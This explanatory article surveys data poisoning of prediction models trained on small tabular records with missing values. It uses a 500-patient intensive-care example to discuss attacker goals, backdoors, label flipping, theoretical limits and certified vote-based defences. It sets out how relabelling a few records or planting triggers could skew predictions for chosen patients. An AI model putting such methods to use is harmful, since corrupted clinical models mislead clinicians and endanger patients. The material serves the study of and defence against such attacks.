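# Data poisoning of predictive models trained on small, incomplete records

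## Small and incomplete records, and how training data can be poisoned

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, to change its later predictions. Researchers first demonstrated it in computer security, against programs that generated signatures for network worms (2006) and against spam filters (2008), according to the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Research then moved largely to images. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers on poisoning in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and noted that the vast majority of the literature deals with image classification. Image datasets often contain tens of thousands of examples, and every pixel has a value. Many models in daily use learn from smaller, incomplete datasets, such as a table of a few hundred patients or borrowers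 with many missing values.

### A model trained on 500 patients

Each row of such a table is a record. It holds features (age, blood pressure, laboratory values) and usually a label, the outcome the model has to predict. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate which intensive-care patients will die, and it has 500 records of past patients. Fifty of these patients died, and a third of the records lack a blood lactate value. A training algorithm such as logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability of death. It chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible, without checking whether those outcomes are true.

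A table of this size is ordinary in medicine. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 119 clinical models published in a single month of 2020. The median study had 669 records and 137 events (deaths, complications or whatever the model was to predict). After researchers had set aside test data and dealt with missing values, the medians were 603 and 100. The reviewers could calculate how many records a reliable model would have needed for 94 of the studies, and 73% of those had too few. Studies that use machine learning do not seem to have larger tables. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, a review of cancer models, reports a median of 647 people and 195 events.

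NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies samples in it. Altering a new patient's record after the model has been trained is a different attack, called evasion. Evasion does not change the model, so the error is limited to that one input, whereas a poisoned model keeps making the error until someone retrains it on clean records.

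Tabular foundation models make it harder to distinguish poisoning from attacks at prediction time. These models are pretrained, mostly on synthetic tables, and predict a new row's label from labelled rows supplied as context, without training on them. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) treats false rows in the context as poisoning, because the context takes the place of the training data. However, the false rows take effect at prediction time, and the attacker can delete them afterwards.

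### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning by its goal. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Someone who wanted the hospital to abandon its model would choose this kind. A targeted attack changes the model's predictions only for chosen cases. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned records share a pattern, called the trigger, and the attacker's preferred label, so the model learns to predict that label whenever the trigger appears. In the hospital's table, a trigger might be a rare ward code together with an oddly precise body weight. The attacker must then get the same pattern into a new patient's record, which is why NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

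An attacker can also target a group of patients, rather than one patient or the whole population. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who picks a subgroup and raises the model's error inside it while leaving accuracy outside it intact. Damage confined to one patient or one small group is hard to notice in a small table because the test results are so noisy. If the hospital holds back 100 records for testing, about ten of them are deaths, and a single missed death lowers the measured detection rate by ten percentage points.

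An attacker may be able to add records, replace them, change their labels (label flipping), delete them or blank out single entries. Adding records leaves every genuine record in place, whereas replacing records removes some of the evidence that would have contradicted the false ones. Deletion leaves no poisoned record to find, so a count of poisoned records misses it. Published experiments usually allow the attacker only one or two of these changes. In the subgroup attacks, the attacker could only add records, while Alparslan's attacker overwrites existing rows, which keeps the table the same size. In the "clean-label" attacks that some studies use, the attacker can influence a record's features but not its recorded outcome.

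*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators as hospital staff with such powers. All of them reach the data through their normal work and need no access to the model's code. Their powers would differ a good deal. A technician who enters laboratory results can falsify or blank a feature without touching the outcome, while an analyst who prepares the training extract could do all of the above.

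Attacks differ, lastly, in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings; a black-box attacker knows little or nothing of them; a gray-box attacker falls in between. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) studied regression on health, loan and housing records. Their black-box attacker collects a substitute data set and practises the attack on it. An outsider would struggle to find a substitute for one hospital's intensive-care records, but an insider may have access to the real ones. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows in advance which cases the model should get wrong, which earlier frameworks had left implicit. For some attacks, only this knowledge matters. Alparslan's attacker, for example, must know the feature values of the target row but needs no information about the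 model. White-box experiments show the worst case, which is useful for testing a defence but may reveal little about what a disgruntled clerk could do.

### Count, rate, and rate within a group

Suppose the attacker changes the labels of five patients from "died" to "survived". The poison count is five, and the poisoning rate is 1%, because the table has 500 records. But only 50 of those records were deaths, so the attacker has falsified 10% of the deaths. A reader who sees only one of these three figures can easily misjudge the attack. In a table of 50,000 records with the same share of deaths, the same five changes would give a poisoning rate of 0.01% and a rate among deaths of 0.1%.

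Studies define the poisoning rate differently. When *p* poisoned records are added to *n* genuine ones, the attacker controls a share *p*/(*n* + *p*) of the training set, but some experiments use the ratio *p*/*n* instead. The difference barely matters when five records are added to 500 (0.99% against 1%), but it is larger when 100 are added (16.7% against 20%). The subgroup study defines its rate α relative to the size of the subgroup, so α = 1 means one false record for every genuine member, which may still be a tiny part of the whole training set. In one of its image experiments, adding 126 pictures, about 0.5% of the training set, produced an error of 74% within the chosen subgroup.

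The relevant group depends on the attacker's goal. It may be the whole table for an indiscriminate attack, but for a targeted one it is the set of records that inform the prediction under attack. If only eight of the hospital's 50 deaths were of patients under 40, relabelling five of those eight would leave the model with very little true information about young patients at risk. Such small groups are common when outcomes are rare. In *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, Gebeyehu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) found a median share of 7.9% for the rare outcome across 117 studies, with a minimum of 0.045%. In one of Alparslan's 30 data sets, a credit-card table, each context of up to 2,400 rows contains only four genuine rows of the minority class. Five false rows of that class would outnumber them while making up roughly 0.2% of the context.

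### Why entries are missing, and what modellers do about it

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms that determine which entries of a table are missing. Let R be the pattern of missing entries. Values are missing completely at random if the probability of R does not depend on the data, that is, if P(R | observed, missing) = P(R). They are, confusingly, called missing at random if the probability depends only on the observed values, so that P(R | observed, missing) = P(R | observed). They are missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A laboratory technician forgets to record a result (missing completely at random), staff leave out a patient's height for reasons related to the weight and sex they recorded (missing at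 random), and a clinician does not order a lactate test because he expects a normal value (missing not at random).

The lactate case is typical of hospital data, where healthier patients tend to have fewer blood results, so a missing result is itself evidence about a patient's health. These ordinary gaps also make it harder to detect an attacker who deliberately deletes entries, because the gaps he creates depend on what he wants to hide and look like the others.

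Modellers usually handle missing entries in one of three ways. The first, complete-case analysis, drops every record with a missing entry. In the running example, this leaves about 333 records, including about 33 deaths if the records of people who died have gaps as often as the rest. Often the two rates differ. Hurst, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of different imputation methods on estimates and model performance*, applied the method to a Canadian health survey and lost 17% of the women and 16% of the men. The share of premature deaths fell from 1.41% to 1.27% among women and from 2.06% to 1.93% among men, so the people who died were more likely than the others to be dropped.

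Imputation fills the gaps with estimates. The estimate may be the column's mean or median, the patient's previous measurement, or the output of a second model that predicts the missing value from the other columns. Multiple imputation draws several estimates to reflect the uncertainty. Digitale and colleagues compared methods on the records of 886 children in intensive care, in which 18.2% of entries were missing. They built a complete synthetic version of the data, removed entries in different amounts and under different mechanisms, and found that the amount of missing data affected performance more than the mechanism did. Carrying the last measurement forward gave the smallest imputation error, but that result depends on frequent measurement and does not apply to a table with one lactate value per patient. Imputation matters for poisoning because it spreads information between records.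 A false lactate value changes the average that fills about 167 gaps, and so affects patients whose records nobody altered.

A missingness mask adds an input for each incomplete feature to show whether the value was measured. Modellers normally combine it with imputation, as in the simulations of *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*. The model can then learn that it is a mildly good sign when no lactate test was ordered. Some algorithms, such as gradient-boosted trees, accept missing values directly and need neither a mask nor imputation.

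Researchers often give little thought to how they handle missing data. Of the 117 studies that Gebeyehu and colleagues reviewed, 56 described their method, 19 of these analysed only complete cases, and only four reported considering why the data were missing. Dropping incomplete records is also common in smaller fields. Six of the 15 studies in *Risk prediction models for pregnancy outcomes in recurrent pregnancy loss* did so, from samples of between 85 and 789 women. Five of the 12 studies in *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy*, a review of models for a disease of the spinal cord, did the same.

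### Filters on genuine tables

Small tables have usually passed through other filters too. Researchers apply eligibility rules so that the records match the question. Digitale and colleagues left out children who had spent less than 24 hours on a breathing tube, because most had probably had it for surgery and would come off it without trouble. Completeness rules remove patients or whole columns. *Eravacycline in Critically Ill Patients with Multidrug-Resistant Gram-Negative Infections*, a study of 40 patients, excluded people with no recorded primary outcome and filled laboratory gaps with medians for its machine-learning analysis. *Construction and external validation of an early warning model for piperacillin/tazobactam-associated hypokalemia* discarded every variable with more than 20% of its values missing. Quality rules flag impossible entries, such as a body temperature of 370 degrees.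 They seem to be the least common, or at least the least reported. Of Gebeyehu's 117 studies, 12 mentioned a check for biologically implausible values.

Filters of this kind can help an attacker. If the five relabelled records in the running example have gaps as often as the others, complete-case analysis removes a third of them and the rates stay about the same. If the attacker chooses complete records, all five survive while other records are removed, and they make up 1.5% of the remaining records and 15% of the remaining deaths. A filter for completeness or plausibility will stop a clumsy forgery, but it checks a record's form and cannot establish whether the record is true. Methods designed to detect poisoning need to be considered separately.

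### Two opposed expectations

Small tables are arguably easy to poison because each record has more weight. Five relabelled deaths lower the recorded death rate by a full percentage point in a table of 500 and by a hundredth of a point in a table of 50,000. A model trained on a small table is also less stable to begin with. The studies that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed considered a median of 19 candidate predictors. With that many, the hospital's 50 deaths come to fewer than three per predictor, whereas the reviewers calculated that a median of about nine events per parameter was needed. Below such a minimum, predictions are unstable even when no record has been tampered with, and it would be surprising if tampered records had less effect. However, instability also makes the result of an attack harder to predict, and some evidence seems to suggest that small tables are not easier to poison.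 Abtahi and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, whatever the size of the training set. If that held for the hospital, an attacker would need to poison at least a fifth of its table. Those experiments were on language models and image networks, and whether the figure applies to 500 rows of patient data is an open question.

One might instead expect small, curated sources to be safer, because fewer people can reach them and somebody can actually read them. This expectation comes from experience with very large data sets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could cheaply tamper with collections gathered from the web, where corrupting 0.01% of the examples can be enough to poison a model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) likewise says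 that scraping more and more of the open web creates new openings for attack, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that vulnerability grows with the size of the model and of the data set. Nobody can check a billion web pages by hand, but a clerk who spent five minutes on each of the hospital's 500 records would finish in about 42 hours.

However, that clerk would need something to check the records against. A false "survived" looks the same as a true one unless the record's provenance, its documented origin and history, leads back to an independent source such as a death register. The staff who fill in the table could also enter false values, even if the public has no access to it.

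The two expectations could both be true, because one concerns the damage that false records do once they are in the table and the other concerns the chance that they get in and stay there. A hospital's records could well be both harder to reach and easier to damage. Experiments that vary the size of the training set can measure the damage but not how hard access is, because the experimenter grants it. Evidence about access has to come from incidents, surveys and checks on where records originate.

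## Mathematical limits on how many false records a learner can tolerate

The damage a false record does once it is in the table can partly be calculated. For simple models, a short formula is enough. For learners in general, there are theorems, and one well-known conjecture, about how many false records even the best method could withstand.

### The pull of one record

The simplest model is an average. Let N − 1 genuine values have mean m, and let an attacker add one record with value x. The new mean is

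((N − 1)m + x)/N = m + (x − m)/N,

so the false record moves the mean by (x − m)/N, its distance from the genuine mean divided by the number of records. About 333 of the 500 hospital patients have a lactate value. If those values average 2 millimoles per litre and the attacker adds a patient with 30, the mean rises by 28/334, or 0.08. In a table a hundred times larger, the same record raises it by 0.0008.

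Nothing in the formula limits x. An entry of 3,000 would raise the small table's mean by about 9, and only a range check would stop it. Once a check caps x, the attacker has to add more records to move the mean further. Adding k false records moves it by k(x − m)/N, where N counts every record in the table. For an average, the damage therefore depends on the poisoning rate, k/N. If the table is a hundred times larger, it takes a hundred times as many false records to shift the mean by the same amount.

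Some records affect a fitted model much more than others. Statisticians estimate each record's effect with an influence function, as Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) explain in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. Training finds parameters θ that solve Σ wᵢG(θ, dᵢ) = 0, where dᵢ is a record, G is its contribution to the equations and every weight wᵢ equals 1. Deleting a record means lowering its weight to 0. The record's influence score ψᵢ is the rate at which the result of interest changes with wᵢ, so deleting the record changes the result by about −ψᵢ. Deleting several records changes it by approximately the negative sum of their scores.

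In a linear regression with one predictor x, measured from its mean, the influence of record i on the slope is ψᵢ = xᵢeᵢ/Σxⱼ², where eᵢ is the residual, the gap between the recorded outcome and the predicted one. A record has a large influence only if its feature value is unusual and its outcome is far from the line. Leverage measures how unusual the feature value is (in this model it is xᵢ²/Σxⱼ²), and a record's effect on the prediction for its own feature values is roughly its leverage times its residual. The leverages in a regression with p parameters add up to p, so with 20 parameters the average leverage is 0.04 in a table of 500 records and 0.0004 in a table of 50,000. A patient with a rare combination of features can have a leverage many times the average.

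The same approximation works for label flipping in logistic regression. A model with no features predicts the overall death rate of 10% for everyone. Relabelling five of the 50 deaths as survivals should change the log-odds of death (the scale on which logistic regression adds up its features) by about −5/(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) = −0.11, and the exact change is −0.12. If the model instead gives a separate death rate to the 80 patients under 40, eight of whom died, and all five relabelled deaths are in that group, the approximation gives −0.69 but the exact change is −1.05. The predicted risk for these younger patients falls from 10% to below 4%. Influence scores work well when the attacker changes a small fraction of the records that affect a prediction, but they can badly understate the damage in a small group.

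### How few deletions reverse a finding

Broderick and colleagues use influence scores to test published results. For a given share of the records, they look for the set whose removal would change a result the most. Trying every set is impractical, since there are over a billion ways to choose four records out of 400, and testing them at one second each would take 33 years. Instead, they drop the records with the highest influence scores and refit the model once to check whether the result reverses.

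In a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, access to loans appeared to lower household business profits by 4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of 0.40 dollars. Removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, changed it to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars. The original estimate was far from significant, so the change of sign is less worrying than the significant result produced by removing 15 households. In other economic studies, removing under 1% of the records could reverse significant findings, while some findings survived the removal of 5% or even 10%.

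A finding is fragile in this sense when Δ/σ ≤ T, where Δ is the change that would overturn it, σ is the noise (the standard error multiplied by √N), and T depends mainly on the share of records removed. For a share of 1%, T is about 0.027 if the influence scores are normally distributed, and it cannot exceed 0.0995 whatever their distribution. Because N does not appear in the condition, a larger table does not protect a finding against losing a fixed share of its records.

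When a finding just reaches the usual threshold of significance, reversing its sign requires deleting a smaller share of the records in a large table than in a small one, because a large table can make a very small effect significant. Such a finding has Δ/σ = 1.96/√N, which is 0.088 for 500 records and 0.0088 for 50,000. With normally distributed scores, reversing the sign takes about 20 deletions in the small table (4%) and about 140 in the large one (0.3%).

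An attacker who can replace records can do at least roughly as much damage as one who can only delete them, since he can swap an influential record for an unremarkable one. The method also works for any result that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, including one patient's predicted risk.

### A poisoning rate that defeats every learner

Influence scores describe one model, but the best-known limit on tolerating false records, proved in 1988, applies to any learning method a hospital might choose. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, considers an attacker who knows the true rule and the learner's method, and who has a probability η of being able to replace each record. If η is at least ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error below ε, however many records and however much computing time it has. For an error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%, or about 45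 records in 500. For an error of 1%, it is just under 1%, or about five records in 500.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which can be applied to the hospital. Suppose the hospital sees only two kinds of patient. The common kind, 90% of the total, always survives. The rare kind either always survives or always dies, and the learner has to find out which. Whenever the attacker can supply a record, he inserts a rare patient with the wrong outcome. At η = 1/11, a table of 500 records contains on average 45 rare patients with the true outcome and 45 with the false one. The table would look the same if the opposite rule were true, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error of 10%. Collecting more records doesn't help, because it adds true and false outcomes for rare patients in equal numbers on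 average.

The exact figure depends on definitions. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), nearly twice as high. An attacker who can choose which records to alter needs fewer. If the genuine table has 50 rare patients, relabelling 26 of them (5.2% of the table) gives most of them a false label. Diochnos uses "poisoning" only for attacks with this choice and calls attacks without it noise.

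Random clerical mistakes are far less harmful. If clerks record 20% of outcomes wrongly at random, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. Given enough records, the better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, and the same holds for any random error rate below one half. Auditors who find 5% of outcomes wrong therefore can't tell much about the harm without knowing how the mistakes arose.

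A learner trained on a small table cannot tolerate even as much noise as the Kearns and Li limit allows. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner facing a noise rate that is Δ below the limit needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ records. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of records that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The clinical studies that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed had a median of 19 candidate predictors, and a linear rule with 19 features has a d of 20. With the unknown constant set to one and a target error ε of 10%, such a rule trained on 500 records can tolerate a noise rate of at most 4.6%, or 23 false records instead of the 45 that the limit allows.

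Kearns and Li also proved that, for any finite family of rules, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest records works as long as the rate of false records, η, is below ε/4 and the sample is large enough. For a target error ε of 10%, that means a rate below 2.5%.

### An attacker with one patient in mind

The attacker in these theorems wants to raise the overall error. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) considers an attacker who wants a wrong prediction for a single case. This attacker sees the whole training table, knows the target record and may replace up to b of the N records. The paper finds that the outcome depends on how b grows with N.

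If the number of poisoned records, b, grows more slowly than the total number of records, N, any task that is learnable from clean records remains learnable. A simple method is to draw √(N/b) records at random and train only on those. The chance that the draw includes a poisoned record is at most √(b/N). With five poisoned records in 500, the learner trains on ten records and the risk is at most 10%. With five in 50,000, it trains on 100 records and the risk is at most 1%. Under this condition, the sample grows and the risk shrinks as N increases, which is enough to prove that the task remains learnable.

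The guarantee is nearly useless for a small table. If the learner needs 100 clean records and the attacker has five poisoned ones, the random draw requires a table of 50,000 records, and it works only if the attacker cannot predict which records the learner will draw. To defend against an attacker who can, Gao and colleagues take a vote among models trained on separate parts of the table, which by their formula requires more than 28 million records. These sizes are sufficient, and much smaller tables may be too, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a table of 500.

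If b is a fixed share of N, however small, learning can fail completely. The proof uses patients whose two features of interest place them on two parallel rings, one directly above the other. Patients on the upper ring survive, patients on the lower ring die, and a flat plane between the rings separates them. To attack a patient on the upper ring, the attacker relabels everyone on a short arc around that patient and everyone on the opposite arc of the lower ring. A slightly tilted plane now fits every label. A learner that would find the tilted plane if it were the true boundary must also find it here, and therefore misclassifies the target. Because this attack works on any target, the error approaches 100%.

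That figure is easy to misread because the attacker prepares a different poisoned table for each target, and any one table misleads the learner about very few patients. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the two arcs together contain less than 1% of the population.

The theorem also applies only to learners that would reach an arbitrarily small error on clean data. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that a learner can do much better if it accepts some error from the start. When a perfect rule exists, the lowest achievable error under targeted poisoning is on the order of dη, where d is the VC dimension and η is the poisoning rate. Such a learner in effect ignores details as fine as the short arcs on the drum, so an attacker cannot exploit them, but it would also miss a real exception of that size. For a linear rule with d = 20 and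 a poisoning rate of 1%, dη is 20%. Up to an unknown constant, an attacker who controls five records in 500 could therefore corrupt the predictions for a fifth of all patients, although he would have to target them one at a time.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning an individual prediction can tolerate. For a given patient, n is the smallest number of clean records from which some reasonable learner would usually predict correctly. The paper conjectures that in a table of N records, an attacker who inserts or removes on the order of N/n of them can reduce any learner to guessing about that patient. At that dose, a random sample of n records contains about one poisoned record, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

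Their main argument concerns two possible worlds that call for different predictions. Suppose that 1% of patients have a rare ward code. In world U these patients die, in world V they survive, and the worlds are otherwise identical. The total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event, is then 1%. Wang and colleagues prove two facts about such pairs:

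- Telling U from V with reasonable confidence takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean records. Here that is about 100, because a learner has to see a patient with the rare code before it can know anything about them.
- An attacker can make a table from U indistinguishable from a table from V by altering δN records on average. In a table of 500, that is five.

If n is about 1/δ, the attacker's δN records are the same as N/n.

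They do not prove the conjecture in general, but they verify it for three kinds of task. In the first, the learner can already sort the records into k groups and only has to learn which label belongs to each group. This takes on the order of k clean records, and poisoning a share of about 1/k defeats every learner. In the second, the inputs have unrelated labels that the learner can only memorise, and the number of distinct inputs takes the place of k. In the third, each class forms a round cloud (a normal distribution) in feature space, and the share of poisoned records needed also depends on how clearly the two classes nearest to the patient differ.

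For a table of N = 500 records and a task that takes n = 100 clean records to learn, the rule gives 500/100 = 5 poisoned records, a rate of 1%. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because nobody knows the constant in front of N/n. A constant of one half would give two or three records, and a constant of three would give 15. With N = 50,000 and the same n, the rule gives 500 records, again 1%. If the learner needed only 50 clean records, the number of poisoned records would double in both tables.

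The dose also varies from patient to patient. A typical patient resembles many others, so n is small and the dose large. If only two patients in the table have a certain ward code, relabelling those two may be enough. Many clinical models could be in this position for most of their patients, since most of the studies that Dhiman and colleagues could assess had too few records for a reliable model. When N is smaller than n, the dose is less than one record. (The comparison is rough, as the reviewers' requirement concerned the stability of the whole model and n concerns one prediction.)

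The conjecture limits how many false records the best possible learner could tolerate, and ordinary learners may tolerate far fewer. Experiments that find that roughly the same number of false records is enough at every table size would therefore not refute it. The conjecture also concerns targeted attacks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that reasoning from single targets may overestimate the power of indiscriminate attacks, because one set of false records has to work against every patient at once.

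The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues supports the same trade-off. Learning a rule from clean data to within an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε records, and the theorem implies that a learner can keep the error at ε under targeted poisoning only while η is below about ε/d. The tolerable rate is again one divided by the number of clean records needed. However, the conjecture is much stronger than the theorem, because it covers every task and every patient, while the theorem was proved for the hardest population that each family of rules can face.

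### When the features do not settle the outcome

Most of these results assume that a perfect rule exists. None exists in intensive care, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. This changes the limits, in some cases to the attacker's disadvantage.

If 500 patients have identical features and each has a 55% chance of dying, the best prediction is death, and a majority vote of 100 clean records reaches it about five times in six. With N = 500 and n = 100, N/n would put the lethal dose on the order of five records. But the attacker has to relabel about 25 of the roughly 275 deaths to remove the majority. If the chance of dying is 51%, the vote needs about 2,500 clean records to be equally reliable. In a table of 50,000, N/n is then 20, while removing the majority takes about 500 changes. The ratio between the two figures keeps growing as the odds approach even,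 so no constant factor relates them across all noisy tasks. The weak point in the two-worlds argument is that 1/δ is only a minimum for n, and noisy outcomes can push the real requirement far above it. For such tasks, N/n may be much too pessimistic.

Noise helps an attacker when the odds are nearly even. If each patient's chance of dying is exactly 50%, the number of deaths in a table of 500 typically differs from 250 by about 11. By relabelling 22 records (4.4%), an attacker can obtain whichever majority he wants about 97% of the time. In a table of 50,000, he needs about 220, or 0.4%. In such cases, the number of records he must relabel grows with the square root of the number in the table, so the share he must relabel falls as the table grows.

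*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can soften such attacks by choosing its rule partly at random. Rules that fit the table better get a higher probability, and changing a few records shifts these probabilities slightly rather than flipping the answer. The error beyond that of the best available rule is then on the order of √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better in the worst case. At a poisoning rate of 1%, √(dη) is 10 percentage points for d = 1 and about 45 for d = 20. A hospital may not want a model chosen partly at random, but deterministic learners do worse. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can at least double their error in some tasks, which brings an error near 50% close to 100%.

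To see the role of d, suppose the 500 patients are divided into 20 groups, and records in one group are of no use for predictions about another. Each group has about 25 members, so an attacker who puts five poisoned records into the target's group controls 1% of the table but 20% of the records relevant to the prediction.

### From the theorems to a table with gaps

The attackers in these proofs know more than most real ones would. Gao's attacker sees every training record and the target, and Wang's knows the distribution of the clean records. The populations are often contrived as well, like the two kinds of patient or the rims of the drum. A clerk with less knowledge, attacking an ordinary table, might need many more false records than the theorems suggest. But an ordinary model might also fail long before it reaches any of these limits, as the average did when a single absurd lactate value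 went unchecked. The theorems show which guarantees are impossible for any defence, but give little idea of how likely a particular attack is to work. Several also omit constants that could change the number of false records needed from five to one or to 50.

The theorems also assume that every record is complete. Complete-case analysis, which drops records with missing values, would leave the hospital with about 333 records and lower the dose for n = 100 from about five to about three. It would not remove any false records that have no gaps.

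The limits that apply to every learner still hold with imputation if imputation and training are treated as a single learner and the false records are counted in the original table. But imputation can break the protective methods. Training on a small random draw, for example, works because most draws contain no poisoned record. If the hospital fills the gaps before the draw, using averages from the whole table, one false lactate value affects about 167 other records, and hardly any draw is free of its influence. To keep the guarantee, the hospital would have to draw first and then impute using only the records in the draw. In the earlier example, a draw of ten records would have six or seven lactate values from which to fill the gaps.

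## Proofs that a given prediction survives false or missing entries

The theorems above concern what learners can achieve across many possible tables. A hospital with one table may instead want to know whether false records in it could have changed a particular patient's prediction. A certificate is a proof that they could not have, provided the attacker altered at most a stated number of records or entries.

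### What a certificate guarantees

Let T be the training table, L the learning algorithm and x the new patient. Let Δ(T) be the set of all tables that differ from T by no more than the attacker could have changed. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) define the prediction for x as robust if L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every table T′ in Δ(T).

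A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a certificate. Suppose a researcher relabels five of the hospital's 500 records and the prediction stays the same. There are about 255 billion ways to choose five records out of 500, and the researcher has ruled out one of them. A certificate needs an argument that covers all of them at once.

Most such methods never certify a prediction that an attacker could change, but they also fail to certify some that no attacker could change. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) therefore distinguishes three results. A prediction is certified if there is a proof that it is robust, falsified if the search finds a set of records whose removal changes it, and unknown otherwise. Many methods can only return "certified" or "unknown", and readers can easily mistake "unknown" for "vulnerable".

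A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, warn that their tool may certify that a model will always give the wrong answer. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) describes some recent theory that does certify correctness, but it assumes that a perfect rule exists, and none does in intensive care.

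Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test cases whose predictions are both correct and certified. This measure can overstate a model's usefulness when the outcome is rare. A model that predicted survival for everyone, whatever the table contained, would be immune to poisoning and correct for 90% of the hospital's patients.

### Splitting the table and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a certificate that works with almost any learning algorithm. They split the records into disjoint parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. Inserting or removing a record changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction survives any

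⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

insertions or removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, one vote comes off the gap first.)

Suppose the hospital divides its 500 records into 25 parts of 20 and trains one model on each part. For a new patient, 20 models predict survival and five predict death. Inserting or removing up to seven records cannot change the result, because each record affects at most one model's vote, and seven changed votes would still leave survival ahead by 13 to 12. Inserting or removing an eighth record could reverse the result.

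Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered record may be assigned to a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only three altered records. Levine and Feizi give a stronger guarantee when the attacker can change only labels. They assign records to parts by their features alone, so a relabelled record stays in the same part. The vote of 20 to 5 then withstands seven relabelled records. In this version, every model can also learn from the features of all 500 records, because the attacker has not changed them.

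*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, protecting the vote on a record that carries a trigger as long as the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned records.

The proof requires that the part a record goes to depend only on its own contents, that training give the same model every time, and that nothing computed from the whole table reach the individual models. Levine and Feizi found and corrected a violation of the last condition in earlier code, which scaled each subset of the images with constants calculated from the full training set. Filling in missing lactate values before the split would be the same mistake, so here too the hospital would have to split first and impute within each part.

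The larger problem for a small table is that each model learns from only 20 records. Each part contains two deaths on average, and about three of the 25 parts would contain none, so their models could only learn to predict survival. A patient at high risk might get 13 votes for death and 12 for survival, and the certificate would cover no changes. If the hospital used five parts of 100 records instead, each model would train on about ten deaths, but even a unanimous vote of 5 to 0 would cover only two insertions or removals, or one altered record.

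Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on images. With the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of ten kinds of object, they obtained these results:

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived by at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none, as the vote was wrong on most images |

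Handwritten digits are an easier case. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 images of digits into 3,000 parts of 20, the same size as the hospital's parts, and trained a model on each. A single model was right only half the time, but the vote of all 3,000 was right 93% of the time, because the large number of models made up for their weakness. For half the test images, the prediction provably survived 509 insertions or removals. With 25 models and the same vote shares, it would survive only about four.

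If the parts stay the same size, the number of false records that the method can withstand grows in proportion to the number of records in the table. Wang and colleagues argue that no defence could do much better if their lethal dose conjecture is true and the models in the vote learn from as few records as possible. However, the hospital cannot know in advance how wide the gaps in the vote will be. Gao and colleagues point out that certificates of this type depend on how the models perform at prediction time, which can only be checked empirically.

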